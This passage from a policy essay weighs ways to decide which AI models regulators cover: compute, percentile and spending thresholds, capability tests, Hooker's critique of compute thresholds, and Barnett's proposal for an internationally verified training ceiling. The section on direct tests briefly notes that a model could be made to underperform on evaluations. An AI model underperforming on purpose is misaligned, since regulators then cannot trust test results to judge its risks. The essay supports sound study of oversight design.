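A threshold tied to the largest training run rises with the industry's spending and would keep the regulator's workload fairly stable, although Kumar and Manning estimate that it would cover between 6 and 35 models a year. But the threshold depends on a single run, which may be unusual. The largest notable model used 46% of the training compute for all notable models in 2020 and 15% in 2022. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest run and one company trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27 FLOP. The law then stops covering competitors' models below that level, though they are no safer than before. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep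 secret.

Ranking models by capability avoids that problem. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) suggests focusing on models in the upper percentiles of a regularly updated set of benchmarks. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so the line rises as incomes grow. But a model's percentile depends on which other models are on the list. The top 5% of 100 models is five models, and if developers add 900 weak ones, it becomes 50. A percentile rule also selects some models for scrutiny even when none is dangerous, and too few when many are. A model that drops out of the top group can still do everything it could before, so the law should keep covering it.

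Combining criteria can reduce the share of dangerous models a law misses or the share of harmless ones it covers, depending on how the law joins them. Suppose that each of two criteria misses 30% of dangerous models and covers 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A rule that applies when a model meets *either* criterion misses 9% of dangerous models but covers 36% of harmless ones. A rule that requires *both* covers only 4% of harmless models but misses 51% of dangerous ones.

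In practice the errors often aren't independent. A small distilled model can stay below both a compute threshold and a parameter threshold for the same reason, so adding the second helps little. Compute and the number of users make a better pair, and Annex XIII already treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. But that number will also go out of date as more businesses adopt AI, and a combined rule has several numbers to revise instead of one.

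Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models, with a trigger such as a developer's spending on AI research. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) also mentions regulating developers as an alternative to the compute threshold, which distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining. A company can't escape such a rule by training a model more efficiently, and the rule covers models the company uses only internally. It also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights from theft or letting employees report dangers.

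At $2 for an hour of chip time, training the startup's model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $28 million. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year and a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, matching the model a year later would cost about $3.3 million. A spending threshold of $500 million would miss a growing number of developers who can afford that. Like any fixed dollar limit, it would also cover more companies as the industry grows.

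Direct tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate. Stan reports that the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August, even before their release. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules for choosing independent experts to help. But the Commission can test the startup's model only if it knows the model exists, and only after the startup has trained it. Tests also saturate, and the developer could make the model underperform.

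These weaknesses are a reason to use different rules for different duties. As in California, a compute threshold could trigger the light duties and the company's size the heavier ones, but the threshold would be low enough to cover both developers. For the startup, the regulator could run the capability test at public expense, and only a bad result would lead to costly safeguards. Someone would still have to revise the compute threshold, but a threefold error would matter much less than it does when one number determines every duty.

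### Hooker's criticism and the case for a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, made the best-known attack on compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. In a passage quoted by Ansari, Hooker called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker also objected that governments had never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Hooker's arguments do not depend on that interest.

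Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudged the purpose of compute thresholds. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and should not usually decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They defend it only as a first filter, which has to be cheap and available before training begins, and capability tests are neither. They compare this filter to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

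Later evidence supports Hooker on how quickly the numbers would go out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. They also thought post-training was unlikely to make up for generations of growth in compute. Reasoning training soon weakened both arguments. R1-Zero's reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and o3 overtook GPT-4.5 despite being built on a weaker pretrained model.

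Cohere points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, an earlier model with more than 20 times as many parameters. This is a good argument against leaving a compute threshold fixed for years, but it does not show that compute is useless for comparing models from the same year. A first filter makes that kind of comparison if officials keep the threshold current.

Hooker also worried that the thresholds applied to almost no existing models and would have no practical effect. The 10^25 threshold soon applied to more models, and it now covers many that are no longer near the frontier. The 10^23 threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110 was too broad almost from the start. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold without being clearly more dangerous than its predecessors.

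Replacing compute with benchmark rankings would not have solved the problem, because benchmarks went out of date just as quickly. A compute threshold of 10^25 operations would also have identified, before anyone had tested them, the Claude models that California's law misses. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that compute is useful as an initial filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny.

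But their defence depends on regular updates, as does the argument of *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which says a threshold should come with a mechanism for changing it. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Secretary to update its thresholds regularly, but they were still the same when President Trump revoked it 15 months later. The EU's threshold has not changed either. Ansari sees the literature settling on compute as a useful preliminary screen but not a complete system of regulation. Hooker would accept much of that, having proposed keeping compute as one measure in a broader index. The main remaining disagreement is whether governments will keep the screen up to date, and so far Hooker's pessimism looks justified.

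### When the threshold is a ban

If a reporting threshold is out of date, officials miss some information, but if a ceiling on training is out of date, developers can train the models it was meant to prohibit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines what governments would need to impose such a ceiling if they came to believe that further development was too dangerous. The plan he considers is based on an international agreement that Scher and others drafted in 2025. Governments would ban training above the ceiling, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and let other countries verify all of this.

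Barnett prefers to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it because controlling it afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a developer deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival government. Capability tests come too late, so the ceiling has to rely on something officials can measure before training.

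The ceiling would have to keep falling, along with the size of the chip clusters that governments can safely ignore. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 1.3 × 10^22 in a year. If a catastrophically dangerous model takes 10^25 FLOP, a secret project could train it in a year with about 800 such chips. At g = 10, it would need about 80 chips one year later and 8 the year after. At g = 3, it would need about 260 and then 90. Developers may also learn to spread one training run across many small clusters, each legal by itself. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but a skilled developer might hide the traffic.

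Instead of lowering the ceiling, governments could slow g. Barnett's earlier study of pretraining innovations suggests that limits on computing power alone would not be enough, and Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. The restrictions would ideally cover only work that makes AI more capable in general or makes distributed training easier. Officials could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks this might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, and a programme that hired them would be hard to hide. But researchers could move abroad, countries might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, and the restrictions would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

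A ban would cause large losses. Investors have put large sums into data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and people would miss out on whatever medical or scientific benefits the banned models would have brought. Barnett would let people keep using existing models, which would reduce these losses. But other countries would want to inspect military sites, and in extreme cases enforcement might require force. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. Counting missiles, though, is much easier than establishing that nobody has discovered a better training method.

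A falling ceiling would also ban more and more harmless work. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so within 14 months, a ceiling that started at 10^25 and fell tenfold a year would ban training a similar model. Under an ordinary filter, the developer could test the model and show that it was safe, but a ban would prevent the developer from training a model to test. Officials could exempt narrow projects, such as models that predict the weather, but they would need to monitor the chips closely enough to know that the developer was training what it had promised.

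Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point at which control becomes impossible and argues that governments should therefore prepare early. The paper's immediate recommendations are much milder than a ban. They include finding out where existing AI chips are, building location tracking into new ones, keeping chip production concentrated among a few suppliers, and requiring companies to report their models' capabilities. Most of these would also give a government that never wanted a ceiling some of the data it needs to revise an ordinary threshold. But buyers may distrust chips that report their location, and concentrated production leaves every country more dependent on a few factories.
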